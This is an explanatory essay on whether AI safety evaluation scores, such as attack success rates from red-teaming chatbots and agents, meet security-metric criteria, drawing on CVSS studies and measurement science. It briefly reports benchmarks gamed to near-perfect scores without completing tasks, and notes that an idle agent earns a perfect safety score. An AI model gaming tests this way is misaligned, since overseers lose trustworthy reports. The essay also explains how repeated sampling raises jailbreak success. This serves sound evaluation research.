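# Do AI safety evaluation scores have the properties of a good security metric?

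## What makes a good security metric, and how is an AI safety score made?

An AI safety score is a number that summarises how often, or how badly, an AI system misbehaved on a defined test. A developer might report that a chatbot helped with 12% of the harmful requests testers sent it, or that it refused 80% of them. For an AI agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, the score might be the share of tasks in which it took a forbidden step. The best-known score is the attack success rate, which is the share of a test's harmful goals that the system complied with, under a stated rule for counting success.

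Computer security has used similar numbers for much longer, such as the percentage of machines with up-to-date software or the number of hours it takes to notice a break-in. People in that field have also written down criteria for a good metric. Roughly, it should have a unit, give the same result when the same person or someone else repeats the measurement, and allow a fair comparison with last year's figure. Security's own metrics do not always meet these criteria, but the criteria still provide a standard for judging AI safety scores.

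Security metrics and AI safety scores can be made in similar ways. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) describes a phishing test in which an organisation sends its own staff simulated fraudulent emails, sees who responds, and judges the response rate against a set criterion. An AI safety test is more or less the same, with a chatbot in place of the staff and harmful requests in place of the emails.

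### The criteria

Andrew Jaquith's 2007 book *Security Metrics* contains a list of criteria that has circulated widely among practitioners. According to the SecAware blog's *Five characteristics of effective metrics* (2013), Jaquith has five criteria for a metric. People should measure it consistently, without subjective judgments. It should be cheap to gather, preferably automatically. It should be a cardinal number (one that states an amount, so that four is twice two) or a percentage, not a label such as "high" or "medium". It should have at least one unit, such as defects, hours or dollars. And it should be specific enough to its context for a decision-maker to act on it. Rothman (2011), in *Security Benchmarking, Going Beyond Metrics*, considers relevance to a decision the hard part, and cites Jaquith's later remark that metrics "must help someone–usually the boss–make a decision".

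The SecAware blog accepts the list only in part, and two of its objections carry over to AI. The first is that consistency and objectivity are separate, since people can apply a subjective criterion consistently and an objective one inconsistently. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful nearly always takes judgement, whether a person or a model decides, so almost every safety score fails Jaquith's criterion if it is read literally. On the blog's reading, the test is whether the judgement comes out the same each time, which can be checked, and this seems the more useful way to apply the criterion. The second objection is that some cheap metrics are worthless and some expensive ones are well worth the money. Automated safety tests are usually cheap to rerun, but that alone is little reason to favour them.

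The same blog discusses a rival list by Jeffrey Wheatman of the research firm Gartner, who also wants a metric to be controllable, meaning that the people reporting it can change it. An AI developer can lower a failure rate by making the model safer, but also by training it on the test prompts, which may not make it safer on other prompts.

Two publications of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define properties that Jaquith describes only in a phrase. In *Directions in Security Metrics Research* (NISTIR 7564), Jansen (2009) calls a method of measurement reproducible if different competent evaluators, working independently, can get the same result with it. A result is repeatable if the same evaluators get it again in a second assessment. Jansen treats relevance and timeliness as implicit requirements, because a figure that arrives too late is of little use.

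The guide by Schroeder and colleagues, NIST's SP 800-55v1 of December 2024, has seven characteristics:

- Accuracy: the data align closely with the security objectives under evaluation.
- Numeric precision: the data are objective and naturally take real numeric values.
- Correctness: the people who collect the data follow specifications that they set beforehand.
- Consistency: the measurement does not depend on who carries it out.
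- Time-based reference: the data have a fixed reference point in time.
- Replicability: repeating the measurement under identical conditions yields consistent results.
- Unit-based standardization: the data come in standard units and formats.

A third vocabulary comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which brings together international bodies for physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine and technical standards, maintains the standard dictionary, the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012). This is the third edition, and the fourth was still a committee draft in January 2026, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). At that meeting, a working group reported on a workshop about artificial intelligence. One of its members' takeaways was that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology. The table below matches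 the lists by idea, and a dash means that a list has no entry for that idea.

| Idea | Jaquith | Jansen | Schroeder and colleagues | JCGM | Word from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator measures again and gets the same result | consistently measured | repeatable | replicability | repeatability | repeatability |
| Other evaluators get the same result | consistently measured, without subjective criteria | reproducible | consistency | reproducibility | reproducibility |
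| A later value can stand beside an earlier one | – | – | time-based reference | comparability, through a common reference | comparability over time |
| The number captures what it is supposed to capture | – | relevance, in part | accuracy | accuracy and trueness, in part | validity |
| It is a true number | cardinal number or percentage | linearly ordered values | numeric precision | quantity value | number |
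| It has a unit | at least one unit | – | unit-based standardization | measurement unit or other reference | unit |
| The procedure is explicit | – | well-defined method | correctness | measurement procedure | fixed test setup |
| Somebody can afford it and act on it | cheap to gather; contextually specific | timeliness; relevance | – | – | cost and usefulness |

The terms for repeating a measurement are the most likely to mislead. Schroeder and colleagues use "replicability" for what Jansen calls repeatability, and "consistency" for what Jansen calls reproducibility. In psychology, "replication" often means that another laboratory redid the study, so a reader who knows that usage will take "replicability" in nearly the opposite sense. *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications* (Julisch, 2009) uses another term, "precision", and explains it as the reproducibility of measurements,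 but describes repeated measurement of one object under similar conditions. Jansen's usage is also inconsistent. Jansen says that penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, are sometimes not repeatable because they depend on the skill of the individual evaluator, but by Jansen's own definition, differences between evaluators make a test less reproducible, not less repeatable.

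The lists also omit different things. None of Jaquith's five criteria requires a metric to measure the right thing, so a manager can act on a number that is consistent, cheap and in proper units and still be wrong. Schroeder and colleagues come closer with "accuracy", and they give a good example of the problem. The average number of port scans per day (probes from outside that look for a way in) may be accurate, but it does not help an organisation whose stated concern is keeping its public website available. Julisch explicitly requires validity, alongside accuracy and precision. Yee, in *Security Metrics*, asks for quantities that are meaningful for establishing how secure a system or an organisation is, and that are reproducible, objective and able to show progress towards a goal over time.

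### What the metrologists add

JCGM treats agreement between measurements as a matter of degree, while Jansen's definitions refer to "the same result", which implies that measurements either agree or don't. In JCGM's definitions, repeatability is how closely measurements agree when they are repeated within a short time using the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. People usually express either one as a spread, such as a standard deviation. This suits AI better because two runs of the same test seldom give exactly the same score, so it is more useful to know how much the scores differ.

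JCGM also asks that a specification of reproducibility conditions state, as far as practical, what changed and what stayed the same. This request is valuable, and the NIST lists don't include it. When a second laboratory confirms a developer's score, the strength of that confirmation depends largely on whether the laboratory wrote its own prompts or reused the developer's prompts and code.

Intermediate precision is the term for the case in between, where the same procedure is repeated at the same place over an extended period, perhaps with new operators or a new calibration. A developer that reruns its own test on the same model six months later is in roughly that position.

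A measurement can be repeatable, and even reproducible, but still wrong. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on it three times and reads 72 each time, so its repeatability is perfect. A neighbour's accurate scale shows 70, so reproducibility is poor. But if the neighbour's scale came from the same faulty batch, both show 72, and the readings agree even though they are wrong. Similarly, agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that their results are correct when they use the same instrument.

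Some months later, after a diet, the first scale reads 69. The loss of three kilos is real, because the error is the same in both readings and cancels in the subtraction. So a biased scale can still give readings that are comparable over time. They would stop being comparable if the scale's spring softened with age, because the reading would gradually change even if the person's weight did not. Metrologists call this instrumental drift, and JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.21 instrumental drift* explicitly distinguishes it from any change in the quantity being measured.

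Validity depends on what someone claims the number measures. The scale measures weight with a constant error, which its owner can subtract. If a gym used it to report how fit its members are, subtracting the error wouldn't help, because the scale would still be measuring weight rather than fitness.

From here on, repeatability means agreement between results when the same evaluator runs the same test on the same system again. Reproducibility means agreement between results when different competent evaluators measure the same system independently. Comparability over time means that a difference between an earlier and a later score reflects a change in the system, not in the measurement. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The target quantity is the true rate or property that a score is meant to estimate, which metrologists call the measurand and statisticians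 call the estimand.

JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.46 metrological comparability of measurement results* defines results as comparable when they trace back to the same reference. The distance from the Earth to the Moon is comparable with the distance from Paris to London because both trace back to the metre. AI safety scores start at a disadvantage because they have no such unit. JCGM's vocabulary also allows a measurement procedure to serve as the reference, as with Rockwell hardness, a scale for steel that is defined by its test procedure. An AI safety score is much like this, so the details of the procedure matter a great deal.

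### From a hazard to a percentage

Take an invented case. A developer wants to know whether its chatbot helps swindlers, and builds a test of 200 prompts.

Making a safety score begins with choosing a hazard, here "writing messages for fraud". People can disagree about whether this hazard includes a pushy but legal sales letter, or whether a fake invoice counts the same as a fake romance. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. This is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement, so careful testing cannot reduce the total below it.

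Next the testers write the prompts. Suppose they list 50 fraudulent goals and word each in four ways, two blunt and two disguised as a scene for a novel or as staff training material. That makes 100 blunt prompts and 100 disguised ones. If the chatbot fails on 2 of the blunt prompts and 22 of the disguised ones, its overall failure rate is 24 in 200, or 12%. Had the testers written 50 blunt prompts and 150 disguised ones, the same chatbot would have failed on about 34, or 17%. The score therefore depends on the mix of prompts the testers choose. For an agent, the testers would write tasks instead of prompts, for example giving it a mailbox to manage and an instruction to collect money from a list of pensioners. They would also have to choose the agent's tools and simulated surroundings.

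Then they specify the test setup, which is everything around the model during the test. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the sampling settings (which control how random its word choice is), the tools it can use, the reasoning setting (which controls how long it works before answering), the number of attempts and the scoring code. Julisch argues that a security metric is defined by its measurement process, so nobody can measure the "time required to break a password" until somebody specifies the software and hardware. "The failure rate of this chatbot" is incomplete in the same way. The number of attempts alone can change the rate a lot. If a prompt has a 2% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

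Collecting the responses is often mechanical, but chance also affects the results. Most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a draft the next. The provider may run a filter in front of the model that the developer's internal copy lacks. Some requests time out. In the example, 4 of the 200 come back empty.

Next, a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. Say that 160 responses are refusals, 16 contain a fraudulent message that is ready to send, and 20 give partial help, of which 8 would need only light editing. A rule that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would pass a response that apologises in those words and then writes the message. A human judge would catch this, but two people might well disagree about the 20 partial responses. A model acting as judge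 has its own tendencies, which can change when its provider updates it.

What remains is to combine the marks into one number. Every figure below comes from the same 200 responses.

| Rule for combining | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only messages ready to send are failures | 16 of 200 | 8% |
| Messages that need light editing are failures too | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| The same, leaving out the empty responses | 24 of 196 | 12.2% |
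| All partial help is a failure | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Partial help is half a failure | (16 + 10) of 200 | 13% |
| A goal is lost if any of its four wordings produced one of the 24 failures | 11 to 24 of 50 | 22% to 48% |

The bottom row is a range because it depends on how the 24 failures are spread across goals. The 22 failures on disguised prompts could fall on as few as 11 goals, two to a goal, with the 2 failures on blunt prompts among the same goals, or all 24 could fall on different goals. Only this row is an attack success rate as defined above, a share of harmful goals. The 12% is a failure rate per prompt, though someone might well publish either figure under the same name. What such a rate estimates outside the test is a separate question. The refusal rate is 80%, and the refusal and failure rates don't add up to 100% because 12 responses gave help too slight to count and 4 were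 empty.

The 13% differs in kind from the other figures. Those divide one count by another, so each is a clear share of prompts or of goals. The 13% includes half-failures, so it is not a share of anything countable. Schroeder and colleagues would call this a semi-quantitative assessment, where the numbers do not keep their value outside the exercise. Their example is a maturity rating of "level 3", where the 3 stands for a set of qualities. The SecAware blog accepts categories more readily than Jaquith does, but still warns against doing arithmetic on them, since a risk at level 1 is not necessarily half of a risk at level 2. Weighting by severity may be sensible, because a ready-made scam is worse than a vague outline, but the resulting score has no clear unit, so a developer that uses it should also publish the plain counts.

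Much of this spread is harmless if the score comes with an explanation of how it was produced. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that an organisation keep a standard record for each measure, including its formula, scope, data source, date and the people responsible. With such a record, nobody would mistake the 12% for the 18%. Schroeder and colleagues also advise that, where possible, the person who collects the data should not be the one who owns the information, to avoid a conflict of interest. A developer that tests its own model and marks the answers lacks that separation.

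### Who relies on the number

Developers are the first to use the score. They compare it with a limit or with the previous model's score when they decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards. If the limit for the fraud test were 10%, the choice between the judging rules that give 8% and 12% would determine whether the model met it, and so might chance if the test's repeatability is poor. Developers then publish many of the same scores in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and tests. They often present the new model there as safer than the old one, a claim that requires comparability over time.

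The European Union's AI Act obliges the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A regulator that wants to check a provider's figure needs the test to be reproducible. Businesses that buy access to a model are perhaps in the hardest position. They may want to compare suppliers whose scores share a name but come from entirely different tests, and their own customers will enter prompts that differ from the 200 in the developer's test.

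## How well do security's own metrics meet these standards?

Researchers have probably examined the consistency of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) more closely than that of any other security metric. CVSS rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it, and companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or above as critical.

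The formula always gives the same score for the same answers, so any disagreement between scores comes from the answers. The score has no unit, and although it looks like a cardinal number, nothing in the system makes a flaw rated 8 twice as severe as one rated 4.

### Do analysts agree about severity?

FIRST intends the score to be independent of who calculates it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this reproducibility with 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person rated four flaws from short written descriptions. The test focused on three of the eight questions: how close the attacker has to be, for example on the same machine or anywhere on the internet (Attack Vector); whether a victim has to do something (User Interaction); and whether the damage spreads beyond the security boundary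 of the flawed component (Scope).

The table shows how many people gave the answer that follows from FIRST's documentation. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The "reflected" kind works only if the victim clicks a prepared link, while the "stored" kind runs whenever someone visits the page.

| Flaw | Question | Documented answer | Share who gave it |
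|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, malicious image in a PDF | Attack Vector | network | about 70% |
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious PDF | Attack Vector | local | about 60% |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | required | 76% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | required | 58% |
| Both kinds of cross-site scripting | Scope | changed | about 40% |
| Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | Scope | unchanged | about 60% |

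Scope did worst. About 60% of participants answered "unchanged" for all five flaws, whether or not that was correct, so their answers contained almost no information about each flaw. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

A single answer can change the severity band. The reflected cross-site scripting flaw scores 6.1 (medium) with the documented answers. If an analyst changes only User Interaction from "required" to "none", the score rises to 7.2 (high).

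Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how many answers participants got right, but those who consulted the official documents while rating did better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. Some of the inconsistency looks fixable with clearer questions and more visible guidance.

Nine months later, Wunder and colleagues tested something closer to repeatability. They asked 59 of the same people to re-rate two flaws they had rated before, mixed in with two new ones. Of these people, 68% put at least one of the two repeated flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

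These results probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS is in everyday use. Wunder and colleagues chose questions and flaws that experts had called troublesome, and picked some of the least consistent ones for the second round. Analysts at work also know more about a flaw than a short description gives them, and 55% of the participants said colleagues always or often review their scores.

Most participants knew about the problem and still wanted to keep using CVSS. Wunder and colleagues report in their introduction that 80% found it useful and 85% found it inconsistent. Their detailed results differ slightly. Three quarters called it useful, almost half agreed that it was too inconsistent, and an overwhelming majority agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. The 85% probably refers to this last statement, which is a milder complaint than saying CVSS is too inconsistent.

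### Has CVSS improved since then?

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat. The new version removes Scope and scores damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately. Vulners, a vulnerability database, says Scope was removed because it was unclear and led to inconsistent scores. According to the Eclipse Foundation, User Interaction now has three possible answers (none, passive and active), while Attack Vector is unchanged. Version 4.0 therefore addresses two of the three questions that Wunder and colleagues studied, but it didn't settle User Interaction. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) report in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* that the group that maintains CVSS later spent several meetings clarifying that question and revised its guide.

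*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments for people, offers some encouraging evidence on version 4.0. Eight raters answered the version 4.0 questions and ten more questions about the AI agent. Their answers gave the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%. However, this isn't a clean test of version 4.0, because the raters had a detailed rubric and two practice examples, and the final score averages the answers to the two sets of questions, which may hide disagreements. Only 8 of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reached the high band, and if most threats fall in one band, raters will often agree on the band even when their answers differ. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a wide confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

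Zhang and colleagues studied real scores on a much larger scale, though for version 3.1. They compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those published by companies and other bodies. Of 43,997 flaws that both had rated, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. This sample leaves out flaws that the database did not rate itself. If those are counted as agreements, as in one of their analyses, the share falls to about 37%.

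They also looked for inconsistency within a single source. Microsoft had 159 groups of flaws with the same description, weakness type and affected product, and its scores differed within 75 of them. This is weaker evidence of poor repeatability than it seems, because a company may reuse a stock description for different flaws. Scores from different organisations can also differ for a valid reason. For example, a software distributor may turn on a protection by default that makes a flaw harder to exploit in its version. Zhang and colleagues found that consistency had improved since 2025, but severity scores from different sources are still not interchangeable.

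### Penetration tests and the problem of hindsight

Penetration tests have a more basic problem, which is that the results depend on the tester. Given a week to break into the same company's systems, a database specialist and a specialist in login pages will look in different places and may produce quite different reports. Having the same tester repeat the test doesn't fully solve this, since the tester remembers the way in. Jansen recommends standard procedures and refresher training, but expects the problem to last unless automation replaces more of the human work.

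Early assessments also tend to look too good in hindsight. Jansen calls many security metrics lagging indicators because they reflect a change in security only after it happens. People learn about a system's weaknesses over time, partly from successful attacks on similar systems, and later assessments include tests that nobody thought of at first. Jansen's examples include the discoveries of serious weaknesses in the internet's naming system and in MD5, an algorithm that some web certificates relied on. These weaknesses existed before anyone reported them, so earlier assessments of systems that used these technologies were too favourable.

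Patches make this harder to correct, because each one creates a new baseline. Suppose testers find four weaknesses in January, the company patches the system in April, and testers with better methods find seven in June. Three of the seven might have been there in January, or the patch might have introduced them. To find out, someone would have to run the June tests on the January system, which may no longer exist. Jansen warns that no one then revises the original figure, and people go on believing it.

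Simple counts are ambiguous too. Jansen notes that if antivirus software detects more viruses this month, there may be more attacks, the software may have improved, or another defence may be letting more through. The number of harmful requests an AI company blocks is just as hard to interpret.

### Measuring the process instead of the product

Even with better agreement, security numbers might not predict anything. Verendel's 2009 survey, *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis*, covered research from 1981 to 2008 and found that most proposed ways of quantifying security had not been validated against real data. Researchers had borrowed methods from fields such as economics and reliability engineering, often without showing that the assumptions held for security.

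*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws. CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers were later confirmed to have exploited, which is some evidence of validity. But the four systems differed on which flaws ranked highest. Some disagreement is to be expected because they are not all meant to measure the same thing (CVSS rates severity, while another estimates the probability of exploitation), but it still leaves a company unsure which flaws to fix first.

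One response was to record what a product's makers do instead of measuring how secure the product is. The best-known example is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which documents organisations' security practices, such as whether they review designs or test software with deliberate attacks. The fifteenth edition, Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025), covered 121 organisations in eight sectors. TechIntelPro reports that the data come from in-depth assessments and that the framework stayed stable in the sixteenth edition, which makes comparison over time easier. Two assessors are also more likely to agree on whether a company reviews its designs than on how secure its software is.

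Measuring practices is a less valid way to measure security, because a company can follow every practice and still release software with a serious flaw. The fifteenth edition shows that practices can spread without a matching understanding of the risks. According to Black Duck, the use of adversarial tests had more than doubled since the previous edition, but most participants had not identified the new openings for attack that AI had created.

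### Is AI security where software security was in 1998?

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998. Software security then concentrated on penetration testing and buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory), while AI security now concentrates on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). The institute argues that both fields began by looking for individual faults, which cannot show that a whole system is secure. In a talk also titled *No Security Meter for AI*, the institute's co-founder, McGraw (2026), describes how software security moved from outside attacks to code analysis, then to studying a system's design, and eventually to process standards such as BSIMM.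 McGraw expects AI security to develop in a similar way, but does not expect this to produce a security meter.

Much of the comparison is valid. Human red teamers differ in skill, just as penetration testers do. Last year's low attack success rate can understate the risk once someone finds a new way to disguise harmful requests, and each model update resets the baseline, as a patch does. Judging an AI test also raises questions much like those about Scope, such as whether partial help counts as a failure.

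A fix is probably harder to verify in an AI model than in conventional software. A programmer who fixes a buffer overflow can usually point to the changed lines and check that the same input no longer triggers it. A developer who trains a model to refuse one harmful request has no changed lines to inspect, and a reworded request might still succeed.

The institute's evidence does not fully support its case against benchmarks. It cites researchers at UC Berkeley who obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent AI agent benchmarks without completing a single task. This is a serious failure of validity, but those benchmarks test what agents can do, and safety tests need to be checked separately. Safety tests can have a similar weakness. An agent that does nothing never takes a forbidden step, so it gets a perfect safety score, but testers can fix this by also checking that the agent did its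 job. Even if no score can establish that an AI system is secure in general, a score can measure how often the system fails on a defined set of requests. The institute prefers good assurance processes, but nobody will know whether those work without such measurements.

AI evaluations are also easier to repeat than most of the security metrics above. Wunder and colleagues needed nine months and 59 volunteers to collect 118 repeat ratings. A developer can often rerun the same 200 prompts on a chatbot the same day, then ten more times to see how much the score varies. A model with no memory between conversations also starts afresh each time, unlike a penetration tester or an employee who has already fallen for a simulated phishing email.

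Automation guarantees neither repeatability nor validity. The scanner in *Beyond the Mandate* has one part that follows fixed rules and another that uses a language model to carry out attacks. In one setup with five planted weaknesses, the fixed rules found the same three in all five runs, while the language model found one in every run and another in four. The fixed rules were more repeatable, but they missed the weakness that the language model found every time.

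Because AI safety evaluations are easy to rerun, developers can also fix the problem of hindsight, which penetration testers can seldom do. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, a developer can run the new test on both last year's model and the current one. This corrects the old score and shows whether the update made the model safer against that attack. It works only if the developer has kept the old model and can recreate the safeguards that surrounded it.

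## What does an AI safety score measure?

Jaquith wanted a metric to be a cardinal number with at least one unit. AI safety scores appear to fit that description, but so do CVSS scores, which don't really represent an amount. The sensible uses of a score depend on its type of scale. Schroeder and colleagues describe four types, based on a classification by the psychologist S. S. Stevens.

| Scale | What it supports | Everyday example | AI safety example |
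|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | counting the cases in each category | blood type | "refused" or "complied" |
| Ordinal | ranking, medians | "agree" to "strongly agree" | a harm grade from 1 to 5 |
| Interval | differences and averages, but no true zero | temperature in Celsius | rare; arguably an ability estimate from a statistical model |
| Ratio | all of these, and "twice as much" | age, money | the number or percentage of prompts failed |

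Their guide counts only interval and ratio scales as measurement. It treats nominal scales as a way to gather data and ordinal scales as a way to rank.

A failure percentage meets this standard. In the invented fraud test, the chatbot failed on 24 of 200 prompts, or 12%. A score of 0% would mean no failures, and 12% is twice as many failures as 6%.

The unit is failures per prompt, but developers sometimes leave it unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was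 enough to flag a prompt, the total could be from 4 to 20, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. The per-response rate matters more to users because they receive responses.

### From a set of prompts to a population

The 12% describes those 200 prompts, subject to some randomness in the chatbot's answers. It estimates the rate for a wider population only if that population is specified and the prompts represent it. The population could be, for example, all the fraud-related requests that users will send next month. The simplest way to get representative prompts is random sampling, which gives every request the same chance of selection. Developers more often write the prompts themselves or pick difficult ones. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting percentage depends on how difficult they made the prompts.

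Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the tests don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. The tests might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

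One possible fix is to combine test results with data on how common each kind of request is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of test prompts in a category that a model did not refuse by that category's share of real queries. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual prompts. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual content 5.9%. The formula therefore gives one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content, a rate about 800 times as high. (The paper's table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The method assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which may well be false, but it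 does produce a rate for a stated population.

### What averages hide

Harm grades are ordinal, and averaging them can mislead. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran a test that grades responses from 1 to 5 and got an average of about 2.5. Most grades were near either end of the scale, so the average described almost none of the responses.

Renumbering the grades can even reverse a ranking based on averages. Suppose one model gives four answers of grade 3, while another gives three answers of grade 1 and one of grade 5. The averages are 3 and 2, so the second model looks safer. But the grades only show which answers are more harmful, not by how much, so the testers could have called the top grade 25 instead of 5. The second model would then average 7 and look much worse. The medians stay at 3 and 1 either way, although they ignore the one very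 harmful answer. Reporting the share of answers at or above a stated grade is usually better. If grade 4 or above counts as a failure, the first model fails on none of its answers and the second on a quarter.

Testers who weight failures by severity can justify the weights and publish them. Yu and colleagues did this in a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, where experts helped turn four levels of urgency into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A reader who disagrees can change the weights and recalculate the score. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 gave a principled reason for their levels. They suggest CVSS as a model for doing this better, though CVSS users often disagree about scores.

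Averaging scores across hazards also hides which hazards a model fails on. A model that fails on 20% of fraud requests and no self-harm requests has the same average as a model with those figures reversed, but a bank and a school would choose differently between them.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for a single trait behind models' scores on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks. Four of the five include tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of those four, the average pass rate was already 92% to 94%, so these benchmarks did little to separate the 81 models. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, still separated them.

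If a general tendency to refuse alone explained the HarmBench results, one number per model should predict which prompts the model passes, after allowing for each prompt's difficulty. Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the results and trying to predict them. Three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, predicted the hidden results clearly better than one number did. The abilities for direct and longer-context requests were closely related, with a correlation of 0.79. The copyright ability had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with these two, probably because copying a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, two numbers still predicted better than one, though by a smaller margin.

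Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can be good enough for ranking overall safety, but even this may be optimistic for some combinations. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models for bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reliability of a combined score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.88). This interval is too wide to show whether the combined score is useless or very good, so a developer shouldn't base a release decision on it.

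Averages across models can also hide large differences between them. When Gringras ran the models inside a program that split each task into parts, the average safety score fell by 7.3 percentage points. But on the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 got worse by 16.8 points while Llama 4 improved by 18.8.

### What is the score an estimate of?

Many of these difficulties arise because testers choose a calculation before they decide what they want to know. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a target quantity, which is the probability of success under a threat model. They say the threat model has to define this quantity by specifying what counts as a success, the distribution of attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information.

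On their account, two scores can support a claim that one system is safer than another if the quantities they are meant to measure are worth comparing and each score is a valid measurement of its own quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three years, these figures do not show that the new treatment is better, because they cover different periods. Adding more patients would make each figure more precise but would not make the two comparable.

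Two measurements can be compared fairly even if they follow different procedures. To compare how often a chatbot produces toxic speech in English and in French, testers need different prompts but the same definition of toxic speech. Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, either. If a developer has trained only its new model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing for the old and new models.

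### How many attempts count as one?

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear mismatch in how success was measured in a published comparison of two attack methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 responses to each harmful goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and in effect counted the goal as met if any response succeeded. For the other method, they judged a single response per goal.

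This difference in counting could produce a huge gap by itself. If each response has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all 392 fail is 0.99³⁹², or about 2%. The same system would then score 1% if each response is counted separately, and about 98% if one success in 392 responses is enough.

The average success rate on a single try isn't enough to calculate the share of goals a chatbot will comply with at least once over several tries. Suppose two chatbots each comply 10% of the time on a single try. One has a 10% chance of complying with every goal, so after ten independent tries it has complied at least once with about 65% of them. The other always complies with a tenth of the goals and never with the rest, so it stays at 10% after any number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a model's word choice more random. The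 success rate on a single response stayed at roughly 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries rose because more goals had gained a small chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate. An earlier study had reported 31% for one model on 160 unmodified prompts, with one response to each. The new test took 50 responses to each prompt and found at least one success on 83% of them. It also used a different judge and a very high randomness setting, so the number of tries doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the best specialised method in the earlier study had scored 88%, which looks much less impressive when simple repetition reaches 83%.

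The same ambiguity arises when testers try several methods. Suppose three methods succeed on 20, 25 and 30 of the same 100 goals. The average rate is 25% and the best method's rate is 30%. The share of goals on which at least one method succeeds could be anywhere from 30% to 75%, depending on how much the successes overlap. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both the best method's rate and the share of goals on which at least one method succeeds.

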